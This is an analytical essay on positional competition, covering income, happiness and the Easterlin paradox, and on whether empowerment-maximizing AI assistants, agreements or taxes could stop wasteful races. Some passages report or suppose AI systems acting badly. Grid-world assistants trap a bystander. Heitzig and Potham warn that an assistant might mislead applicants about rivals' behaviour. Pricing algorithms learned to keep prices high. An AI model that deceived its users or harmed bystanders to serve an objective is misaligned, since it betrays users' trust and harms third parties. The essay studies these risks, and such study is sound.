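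Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This effect is small for that much money, but it showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the estimate was 0.058 standard deviations. The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as the overall effect on life satisfaction, and could have been due to chance.

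The small 1978 study is consistent with these results. Lindqvist and colleagues converted its figures to the same units and found a happiness gain of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost the same as their own 0.016. The older estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.06.

The Swedish study rules out complete adaptation of life satisfaction, but not partial adaptation. Nobody answered the survey in the first five years after a win, so it would have missed any early surge in satisfaction that faded before then. Early and late winners may also have differed in ways that affected how much they benefited.

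To compare prizes with ordinary income, Lindqvist and colleagues treated $100,000 as about $6,000 a year for 20 years. On that basis, winning money raised life satisfaction about as much as one would predict from comparing people with higher and lower incomes. Their estimate implies that doubling a household's income would add about half a point on the ten-point scale, though this is an extrapolation because few prizes came close to doubling a winner's lifetime income.

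Lottery winners also don't have to work for their money. Swedish winners worked slightly less afterwards and may have become more satisfied with their spare time. Someone who doubled her income by working longer hours would have less spare time, so her net gain would probably be smaller. The winners' neighbours got no richer, so the study cannot show how much of the gain would remain if everyone had won.

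### Other people's incomes

Erzo Luttmer's study *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used survey data on about 10,000 Americans, many of them interviewed in both the late 1980s and the early 1990s. He estimated average earnings in each person's local area based on its mix of occupations and industries, with each area having at least 100,000 residents. Among people with the same income, those in better-paid areas were less happy. The effect was about as large as that of a similar fall in their own income, and it was stronger for people who socialized more with their neighbours.

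Taken at face value, Luttmer's estimate means that if everyone's income rose by the same amount, nobody would be noticeably happier. But people choose where to live, and richer immediate neighbours can also bring benefits, perhaps including safer streets and better services. John Ifcher, Homa Zarghamee and Carol Graham found in 2018 that Americans' well-being was higher when people in their own postcode area were richer, but lower when people in the wider metropolitan region were richer. In the Dutch lottery study, where chance decided whose neighbours became richer, people living near winners did not become noticeably less happy, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

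For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez emailed a random selection of University of California employees about a newspaper website that listed the salaries of everyone at the university. They surveyed staff a few days later. Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had received the email were less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to say they would look for other work. The email did not make employees above the median more satisfied.

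The losses in this experiment had no matching gains, so comparison may lower overall satisfaction rather than just shift it from one person to another. Rank also mattered more than the size of the pay gap. If everyone's pay rose by the same percentage, the ranks would stay the same, and low-ranked employees would have as much reason to be dissatisfied as before. However, only about a fifth of staff responded, and a survey taken within days of the news can't show whether people later got used to it.

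Ricardo Perez-Truglia's 2020 study examined a longer-lasting change in what people knew about each other's incomes. Norwegian tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so anyone could look up a neighbour or colleague. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia estimated that easier access widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. The gaps widened more among people with better internet access, and he found no similar change in Germany, where tax records stayed private.

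This is strong evidence that income affects well-being partly through comparison. The comparison doesn't necessarily involve envy, because other people may have treated richer Norwegians with more respect once they could see their incomes. Comparison must also have contributed to the gap before 2001, since people could already guess a good deal about each other's incomes, so the 29% growth in the gap doesn't mean that comparison accounts for 29% of the benefit of income.

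*The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) cites an Australian study by Wu, which found that spending on visible or positional goods drove the link between income and happiness. This fits the idea that people benefit from money partly because others can see they have it, although richer people may differ from poorer people in other ways that affect both their spending and their happiness.

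### Do richer people keep getting happier?

Within a country, people with higher incomes generally report higher well-being, but researchers have disagreed about whether this stops being true above some income. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being stopped improving above an income of about $75,000 a year, although people kept rating their lives more highly as income rose. Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found no plateau.

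Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, joined by Barbara Mellers. They reported in 2023 that the plateau existed only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. This group's unhappiness fell as income rose to about $100,000 and hardly changed above that. For everyone else, happiness kept rising with income, and among the happiest 30% it rose even faster above $100,000. In 2024, Killingsworth added data on very wealthy people, who were substantially more satisfied with their lives than people earning several hundred thousand dollars a year.

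These studies compare people at different incomes, so they don't show how much of the difference in well-being income causes. In the Swedish lottery data, a windfall raised happiness only about a third as much as comparisons between richer and poorer people would predict, but it raised life satisfaction about as much as predicted. Even if income caused the whole difference, the effect would combine the benefit of having more money with the benefit of having more than others. Evidence that well-being keeps rising with income therefore gives an assistant a reason to make its own user richer, but doesn't show that making everyone richer would have the same effect.

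### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin noticed in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. The Easterlin paradox, now extended to many countries, is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries whose incomes grow faster don't gain more happiness over the long run. Easterlin and O'Connor think this is mainly because people compare their incomes with other people's, which are rising too.

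Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They found that satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as between people in the same country. If people mainly compared themselves with their compatriots, the rise between countries should be much less steep. They also found that happiness had generally risen in countries whose economies grew, though not in the United States. They concluded that absolute income matters a lot and comparison matters less.

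In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin replied that his critics had mixed short-term movements with long-term trends. Happiness falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, as it did in the United States after 2007, but these swings can occur around a flat trend. He added that in many formerly communist countries in eastern Europe, surveys began only after the economy had collapsed, so the data cover the recovery but not the earlier fall.

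The gap between countries may have causes other than income. A later review, also titled *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), describes Easterlin's suggestion that the countries that industrialized first were also the first to introduce worker protections and social safety nets. Those policies could have made people happier even if income had no direct effect. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, partly because richer countries can more easily afford such policies.

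Easterlin and O'Connor used data up to 2019 from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, which began in 1981, and from the Gallup World Poll, which began in 2005. The table compares the average changes they report with the changes we would expect if every doubling of income added half a point of satisfaction, as the Swedish lottery estimate implies. Both columns of changes are rough calculations from group averages, and the table leaves out the formerly communist countries.

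| Countries and survey | Average period | Income growth per year | Expected change in satisfaction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 developed, Values surveys | 31 years | 2.3% | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 25 developed, Gallup | 15 years | 1.7% | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 21 less developed, Values surveys | 24 years | 4.2% | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| 71 less developed, Gallup | 14 years | 3.2% | +0.3 | +0.1 |

In the developed countries, incomes roughly doubled over the longer period, but satisfaction hardly changed. In the less developed countries, satisfaction rose almost as much as expected in the Values surveys, but about a quarter as much as expected in the Gallup sample, which was larger but covered a shorter period.

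Satisfaction can rise alongside growth without growth causing it, so Easterlin and O'Connor test whether satisfaction rose more in faster-growing countries. In 54 countries with long enough records, each additional percentage point of annual growth was associated with an extra rise in satisfaction of only 0.001 points per year. They calculate that at this rate, growth one percentage point faster would take a thousand years to raise satisfaction by one point, or 500 years on the Gallup estimate.

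Whether a thousand years shows that growth is useless depends on how long we should expect the gain to take. If doubling income adds half a point, an additional percentage point of growth should take about 140 years to add a full point, even if people neither get used to higher incomes nor compare themselves with others. The 54-country estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.005 points a year, roughly two thirds of the benefit we would expect from the lottery study. O'Connor reports that the largest of Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates implies about 100 years and presents even this as too slow to matter, although it is slightly faster than the 140-year benchmark.

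Small choices in the analysis can also change the answer. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* repeated the calculation and found that the paradox largely disappeared when it counted one more country as a transition economy, or when it used data from 2020 instead of 2019. The first change is a serious sign that the result is fragile. The second is less persuasive because output fell in 2020 due to the pandemic, which had little to do with long-run growth.

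Researchers also disagree about poorer countries. An Economics Observatory article describes a study covering 2009 to 2019 that found no link between income growth and happiness growth in high-income countries but a positive link in low- and middle-income ones. O'Connor argues that longer data show no such link in poor countries either. Nigeria's income per person, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. The 2009 to 2019 study may mainly capture the recovery from the financial crisis. But Nigeria's decline doesn't show that growth failed to help, because satisfaction might have fallen further without it.

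Even if the paradox holds, comparison may not be the only reason for it. O'Connor cites research by Mikucka and co-authors in which growth was more likely to go with rising satisfaction when income inequality was stable or falling and people kept trusting one another. Other economists propose a cycle they call defensive growth, in which growth damages things people share, such as clean air or trust, and people then work and spend more to protect themselves. A family might buy a house with a garden because traffic has made the street unsafe for children. As in a positional arms race, everyone works harder without getting ahead, but no one has to care about rank for this to happen.

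### When the scale itself changes

Surveys may also fail to record real gains. A common survey question asks people to imagine a ladder whose top rung, 10, is the best possible life for them and whose bottom rung, 0, is the worst. If the best life people can imagine improves, someone needs a better life than before to stand on the same rung. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call this rescaling, and write the difference from adaptation as

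$$\text{adaptation: } LS = f\big(h(c,\bar{c})\big) \qquad\qquad \text{rescaling: } LS = f\big(h(c),\,\bar{c}\big)$$

Here c is a person's living standard, c̄ is the standard she aspires to, h is how satisfied she feels, and f turns that feeling into the number she reports, LS. Higher aspirations make her feel less satisfied under adaptation, whereas under rescaling they change only the number she reports.

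Prati and Senik correct for rescaling by using surveys that ask people to rate both their present life and their life some years ago. Suppose people rated their lives a 6 five years ago and rate them a 6 today, but now rate their life five years ago as a 5. If every point on the scale has shifted up by the same amount, today's 6 is a 7 on the old scale. If the scale has instead stretched from a fixed zero, today's 6 is 6 × 6/5, or 7.2, on the old scale.

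When Prati and Senik applied this method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, the flat trend in well-being became a substantial rise, roughly in step with income per person. But the correction works only if people remember how satisfied they used to be. Easterlin argues that they instead remember having had less money and judge that smaller income by today's aspirations, in which case the same survey answers would reflect no real gain in satisfaction. Prati and Senik acknowledge that nobody has been able to distinguish definitively between the two explanations.

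They do find that life events explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in the corrected scores as in the ordinary ones, which suggests that the correction removes some error. But the same pattern would also appear if people inferred their past satisfaction from what has happened to them since.

Rescaling could also explain some of the evidence for comparison. A person who sees richer neighbours may rate her life lower without feeling worse. Luttmer argued against this explanation of his own results because other measures of well-being and behaviour showed a similar pattern. Rescaling alone also doesn't seem to explain why the Californian employees became more likely to look for other work.

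### How much of the gain survives?

The evidence suggests that income and wealth gains raise well-being less when everyone shares them, but not that the benefit disappears. The Swedish lottery results are hard to reconcile with people adapting fully to greater wealth, and the Norwegian and Californian studies show that part of what a richer person gains comes from comparison with others. The reduction appears to be large in developed countries, where satisfaction rose by only about a tenth of the expected amount over three decades. Some of that shortfall may come from people rescaling their answers, or from other changes that made life worse, rather than from comparison.

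For less developed countries, the two sets of surveys give very different results, and a reasonable discount could be anywhere from small to large. The Costa Rican students' choices, discussed earlier, imply that a little over half the benefit of an income gain remains when everyone else gains too.

A race for income or wealth could be wasteful even if only part of the gain in well-being disappears when everyone gains. As in the earlier example of people doubling their holdings, it is wasteful when the extra work lowers each person's well-being by more than the remaining gain raises it, but by less than one person would gain alone. The loss would be greater if people gave up things that they adapt to less and compare less with what others have. O'Connor notes that Easterlin believed family life and health were among them.

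### Satisfaction and options can move separately

Life satisfaction is a poor measure of how many options people have. In 2020, more than half the world's population was under lockdown and could not travel, work or meet others as usual, yet average life satisfaction worldwide hardly changed. Prati and Senik also point out that Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. People who had fled abroad may be missing from the 2023 figures, but those who stayed had clearly lost many of their options.

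The same can happen when options increase. A new treatment can give a patient many more years to spend as she chooses, even if she still rates her well-being 7 out of 10.

Prati and Senik cite a 2023 study by Yin and co-authors, who found that many countries' scores on the Human Development Index had risen substantially over the long term without their people becoming happier. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Schooling and income are partly positional, so a rise in the index somewhat overstates the increase in people's realized options. Longer lives are the clearest gain, because one person living longer doesn't shorten anyone else's life.

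## Could a different objective, an agreement or a tax stop the race?

A designer could try to stop the race by changing each assistant's objective to consider other people as well as its own user. If the objective stays the same, users could agree to compete less, or a government could make competing more expensive.

### Adding the bystander's options to the user's

The simplest change is joint empowerment, where the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Tessa van der Heiden and co-authors proposed this objective in 2020 and found that it improved coordination in cooperative tasks. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether it would also protect a bystander in the 106 of 110 grid layouts where an assistant that served only its user had taken control away from the bystander.

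That is a much higher rate of harm than the 56% found in random rooms with an assistant that could also push and pull boxes. The rate is higher because all 110 layouts are the same room with the keys and goals moved around. The room has a narrow hallway, and the assistant frees the user by pushing a box to a spot where it traps the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The four harmless layouts had a goal in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking it. Because the other 106 layouts share one floor plan, they are weak evidence of how joint empowerment would work in other buildings.

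With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. An appendix instead lists gains in 51 layouts and losses in 55, so the share with gains may be 48%. Where the bystander gained, her empowerment was about 2% higher than with an assistant that acted at random. In the other layouts it was 0.6% lower, which could be chance. The joint objective mostly prevented harm to the bystander and did little to make her better off than she was with the random assistant.

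With this protection, the user's reward for reaching goals fell significantly compared with an assistant that served her alone, while the bystander's rose. Yang and colleagues suggest that accepting this loss may fit society's values better, but say that this depends on whose interests an assistant should serve. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know which actions are open to each of them. A manager's scheduling assistant might know this about a team of six, but a job applicant's assistant is unlikely to know it about every rival.

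Nobody has tested joint empowerment in a race, but the earlier examples suggest what it would do. In the channel example, ten people at an effort of 10 have 5.0 bits in total. If one of them goes to 100, the total falls to about 4.5, so a joint assistant would advise against it. If all ten go to 100, the total rises to 5.3. The assistant would approve, even though everyone would be working ten times as hard for a combined gain of 0.3 bits, because the sum leaves out effort, as the individual formula does.

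The joint objective does better in the five-year certificate example, where the measure counts the options people lose while they study. Two people have 360 bits between them if both skip the course, 348 if one takes it and 336 if both do, so an assistant with the joint objective would tell both to skip it. Joint empowerment can therefore stop a race only if the measure counts the options people lose by competing.

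A sum also doesn't reflect how the options are divided. Suppose the ten people in the channel example interfere with one another completely, with a coupling of 1 instead of 0.1. If all ten act at an effort of 100, they have 0.8 bits in total. If only one acts at that effort, she has 3.3 bits and the others have none, so an assistant that maximized the sum would keep nine of the ten from acting.

### Protecting people with few options

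*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Heitzig and Potham, proposes a measure that makes this kind of sacrifice harder to justify. It starts from the goals a person might have. For each possible goal g, C is the probability that she attains it, reduced if it takes a long time, given a model of how she and everyone else behave. Her individual power I and the total P for all people h are

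$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,\zeta} \qquad\qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, as in the original definition of empowerment. The parameter ζ makes one certain goal worth more than two goals with a 50% chance each. It must be larger than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. The table shows P for two people when ξ is 1.

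| First person | Second person | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 bits | 0 bits | −0.32 |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | −0.001 |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

The first two rows have the same sum, but P is lower when one person has everything. However much the first person gains, P stays below 0 while the second has no choice at all. This protection weakens as the population grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people cannot make up for the loss of someone's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this guarantee holds only against the gains of one other person. If three people start with 1 bit each, taking the third person's bit raises P if it brings the other two to slightly more than 2 bits each. Protecting one person's last bit against the combined gains of a million others would take a ξ of about 20.

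Suppose each of the forty applicants for the ten hospital posts has only two possible goals, to get a post or to go without one. An applicant can always turn a post down, so she is certain to achieve the second goal, and she has a 25% chance of achieving the first. With ζ at 2, her power is log₂(1 + 0.25²), or 0.09 bits. If she alone earns the certificate, her power rises to 1 bit. If all forty earn it, her power returns to 0.09 bits.

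An assistant that counts only its own user would therefore still recommend the course. A system that served all forty applicants would calculate no gain from sending them all, and a loss if six months of study kept them from other goals. This is an inference from the formulas. Heitzig and Potham analyse simple situations on paper and say they did not investigate how people affect one another's power, as they do in a race.

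The same system might still send ten applicants on the course. Before the hospital fills the posts, P is −5.23 if all forty applicants have an equal chance, and −5.13 if ten know they will get a post and thirty know they won't. The shortlist scores higher because ζ gives extra weight to certainty, which outweighs the inequality when ξ is 1. When ξ is 5, the equal chance scores higher, at −4.88 against −4.92 for the shortlist. Sending ten people on the course wastes less than sending all forty, but someone has to choose the ten.

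### Who sets the weights, and who would buy the assistant?

A small change in ξ thus determines whether forty people get a lottery or a shortlist. Heitzig and Potham derive the form of their equations from axioms, but a designer still has to choose the numbers. They concede that some of the axioms may seem extreme, especially the strong aversion to inequality, and defend them with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. A company that set ξ for its customers would be deciding how much one person may lose for another's benefit, a question people usually leave to courts and elections.

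Customers might also refuse to buy a considerate assistant. In the ten-person contest, competing hard brought the largest gain when everyone else held back, so a user whose rivals all have considerate assistants does best with a selfish one. If her rivals have selfish assistants, she falls behind with a considerate one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out more generally that an AI agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other people have bought. Changing the objective therefore moves the race from the contest to the choice of assistant, unless a rule covers every assistant.

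Heitzig and Potham also warn that their system might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would leave everyone better able to reach their goals. They expect this in dilemmas where most of the stable outcomes are bad, and a positional race is such a dilemma. An assistant could tell each applicant that hardly anyone else is taking the course, and all forty would be better off if they believed it. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the system for any gap between people's beliefs about others and its own predictions. The penalty would discourage lying, but it would also take away one of the system's ways of stopping the race.

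### Bargaining over the limits

People could instead leave their assistants' objectives unchanged and agree on limits. Leshem and Zehavi studied such agreements for communication links that interfere with one another. The links take turns transmitting, and each uses its whole power budget during its turn. Two colleagues could similarly book the best meeting room on alternate days.

Leshem and Zehavi divide time between the links using a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Of the divisions that leave every link better off than competing would, they choose the one with the largest product of the links' gains. In one of their examples, with two links of unequal strength, one link gets 1.6 times the capacity it had under competition and the other gets 4 times.

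Taking turns doesn't always help. If N people share the time equally, each has

$$\frac{1}{2N}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{NP}{s}\right)$$

bits, where P is average effort and s is the background noise. The table applies this to the earlier group of ten, with a coupling of 0.1 and background noise of 1.

| Average effort per person | All act at once | All take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 bits | 0.33 bits |
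| 100 | 0.53 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.54 bits | 0.66 bits |

Everyone would reject the bargain at the lower two levels of effort. It becomes worthwhile at an effort of about 170, when interference keeps people from gaining much by working harder. Leshem and Zehavi prove a similar result for two links, where some division always benefits both once both signals are strong enough.

A cap on effort would suit these ten people better. If they all stayed at 10 instead of going to 100, each would lose 0.03 bits and save nine tenths of the work. Most people would probably accept that trade. But assistants that maximize bits and ignore effort would reject the cap because it leaves each user with slightly fewer bits. To negotiate the restraint their users want, assistants would need information about how much their users mind the effort.

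The cap would also need enforcement, since anyone who broke it alone by going to 100 would rise from 0.50 bits to 1.73.

### Assistants that negotiate with each other

Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could make bargaining worse. Economists have long known that people can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. People can choose only from the human negotiators available, but they may be able to set an AI agent's preferences almost at will. Suppose two assistants have to divide a gain of 100. A user whose assistant refuses anything below 60 gets 60 if the other side will settle for 40. If both users give their assistants this instruction, they reach no deal and lose the whole gain. Hadfield and Koh call this danger a "race to the bottom".

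AI agents might also be able to make promises that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe work on programs that read each other's source code before they act. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, a program can follow a rule such as "hold back if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise compete". If two people submit this program, both hold back. If one of them switches to a program that competes, the other's program competes too, so the switch gains nothing. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

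Real assistants would have trouble meeting the model's conditions. Companies keep the workings of their best AI models secret, and a user could show one program and run another. In the hospital example, the agreement would also have to cover all forty applicants, including those with no assistant. If one applicant took the course anyway, the assistants would have to decide whether the other thirty-nine should take it too.

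Experiments with current kinds of agents give mixed results. Hadfield and Koh cite simulations in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, as well as evidence from petrol stations in Germany. Software can therefore learn restraint in a repeated contest. But that restraint meant higher prices for the petrol stations' customers, and a pact among applicants might harm employers if they rely on effort to find the best people. In another study they cite, language models that are now old cooperated in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but failed at a game in which two players want to coordinate and each prefers a different way of doing so. Deciding which ten of forty applicants should take a course is closer to the second game.

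Formal contracts could help. In research by Andreas Haupt and co-authors, learning agents cooperated better when they could write enforceable contracts with each other. Outside a simulation, a contract works only if someone can identify the parties and hold them to account. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no equivalent of the legal identities and registers that people and companies rely on. They suggest tying each agent to a legally responsible person, or giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. A record of broken agreements would also discourage cheating if agents could not erase or fake it.

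### Signals and caps in medical residency

Institutions have limited competition among people without needing an agreement between AI agents. Medical graduates in the United States apply for specialist training posts, called residencies, through a central service, and a computer then matches them to programmes using both sides' rankings. Many applicants in popular specialties used to apply to 60 or more programmes. The programmes couldn't interview them all and had little idea who really wanted to come. This congestion arose without AI agents. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents that search on people's behalf could congest matching markets enough to cancel out the benefit of easier search.

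In the 2020–21 season, applicants in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) could each send signals to the five programmes they liked best. Steven Pletcher and colleagues reported in *Academic Medicine* in 2022 that applicants got interviews from 58% of the programmes they signaled and 14% of the others. Since people tend to signal programmes where they have a good chance, the researchers also asked applicants which programme they would have signaled next. Only 23% of those programmes offered an interview, so most of the difference probably came from the signal itself.

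The signals work because they are scarce. An AI tool can write as many cover letters as a user wants, but it can't give her a sixth signal. However, programmes did not add interview slots when signaling began, so part of the advantage an applicant gained by signaling a programme came at the expense of people who had not signaled it. Applicants as a group benefit because interviews go to people who are more likely to want the post.

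Some specialties later gave out many more signals. Orthopaedic surgery started with 30, and otolaryngology went up to 25. With that many, a programme can take the lack of a signal as a lack of interest, so there is little point in applying without one. The signals then act as a soft cap on applications, and applicants in these specialties have sent fewer on average. But applicants can also show interest by writing to programme directors or spending a month at a hospital as a visiting student. A visiting month takes far more effort than another application, so a limit on applications may push people toward more demanding ways to compete.

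Hard caps are rarer. The main American application service has none, though for the 2025 season it charged $11 for each of the first thirty applications in a specialty and $30 for each one after that. Ophthalmology, which uses a different matching service, has limited how many interviews an applicant can accept. The limit began around the time interviews moved online during the pandemic, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made. British universities are much stricter and normally let an applicant choose only five undergraduate courses. A central service can enforce such a rule because every application passes through it, but most employers have no central service.

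### China's tutoring ban

China tried to limit the effort behind the applications. In July 2021, the government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in the nine years of compulsory education in core school subjects. It also banned such lessons at weekends and in school holidays, and stopped licensing new tutoring companies. Officials wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents.

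The visible industry almost disappeared. According to a government report to China's legislature in October 2022, the number of tutoring centres for school subjects had fallen by 96%, from about 124,000 to 4,932. Tutoring itself did not necessarily fall as much. Many parents hired tutors to teach at home, individually or in small groups, and some tutors posed as domestic staff. In 2023, the government introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for unauthorized tutoring, which suggests that families were still paying for lessons. Reuters reported in 2024 that the authorities had become more tolerant of the business.

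Under the ban, students still competed in the same exams for places at academic high schools and leading universities, so each family had as much reason as before to seek an advantage. Private lessons at home also tend to cost more than classes, which favours richer families. Such a ban can reduce total effort while making the remaining contest less equal. Without reliable figures on secret lessons, nobody can say how large either effect was.

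The effects of a milder rule in South Korea have been measured better. Several regions ordered tutoring academies to close at 10 p.m., and because the orders took effect at different times, Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi could compare students across regions. Their 2016 paper found no significant fall in the hours or money that families spent on tutoring. High school students turned to forms of tutoring that the curfew didn't cover.

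### Taxing the contest

A tax on effort could reduce waste without forbidding anything. In the ten-person contest, each contestant spends the same total whatever a unit of effort costs, so the tax would not change her total spending. But part of that spending would become revenue the government can use for something else, instead of going to effort that cancels out. The table shows what happens if AI halves the cost of effort and the government then adds a tax that restores the old price.

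| | Effort per person | Cost of the effort | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9 units | 9 | 0 |
| AI halves the cost | 18 units | 9 | 0 |
| AI and a tax of 0.5 per unit | 9 units | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With the tax, each contestant still has a 10% chance and pays 9 for it. The ten of them waste 45 instead of 90, and the public gets the other 45. But if the effort also treats patients or teaches a useful skill, the tax reduces those benefits too. The government must also be able to measure effort, which is easy for job applications, where a small fee would be enough, and almost impossible for hours of study.

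In *Luxury Fever* (1999), Frank instead proposes a progressive consumption tax. A family reports its income and savings, and the difference is what it consumed. If the first $30,000 of consumption is exempt, a family that earns $100,000 and saves $20,000 pays tax on $50,000. The rate rises with consumption, so a family that already spends a lot pays a high rate on a larger house. Frank argues that rich families would lose little, because if they all built smaller houses, their houses would still rank in the same order by size.

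The earlier calculation about housing and free time shows how high such a tax might have to be. If t_H is the positionality of housing and t_L that of free time, households divide their resources in the best way for everyone when the tax rate on housing is

$$\tau = \frac{1-t_L}{1-t_H} - 1$$

and the government returns the revenue in equal shares. If housing has a t of 0.56 and free time a t of 0, the rate is 127%. If free time has a t of 0.41, as the Costa Rican survey suggested for holidays, the rate is 34%. Both figures come from a very simple model, and the distance between them is a practical objection to the tax. A government that used the higher rate when the lower one was right would push people to spend too little on housing.

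Hayek's argument that luxury buyers pay for innovation counts against such a tax. Early mobile phones, for example, cost thousands of dollars, and the first customers helped pay for the networks and factories that later served everyone. A steep tax on consumption might have delayed their construction. Frank replies that the money would go into investment instead, and his reply applies to this tax because families could avoid it by saving.

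How much innovation a consumption tax would put at risk depends on what people buy. Bidding up the price of homes near a good school, houses with a sea view or seats at a famous restaurant doesn't pay for inventions, and positional competition is most wasteful for these goods. The innovation argument is stronger for cars and electronics, where competition for rich customers can pay for better products. The tax covers both kinds of spending, so its critics have a point, but not about the purchases Frank worries about most.

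There is little experience with such taxes. India and Sri Lanka introduced a personal tax on spending in the late 1950s on the advice of the economist Nicholas Kaldor, and both gave it up after it raised little money. From 1991, the United States charged 10% on the part of a boat's price above $100,000, with similar taxes on expensive cars, aircraft, jewellery and furs. Boat sales fell sharply, and Congress repealed most of these taxes in 1993. A recession had begun before the tax did, so the tax was not the only cause. Buyers could also avoid the tax by switching to a used boat or another luxury, which is harder under a tax on all consumption.

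A consumption tax would not curb competition through saving or through time spent. It exempts savings, so it would not have discouraged Chinese parents from saving to improve their sons' chances of marriage, and might have encouraged them. It also would not deter an applicant from studying for six months to get ahead of thirty-nine others, because studying involves very little consumption.
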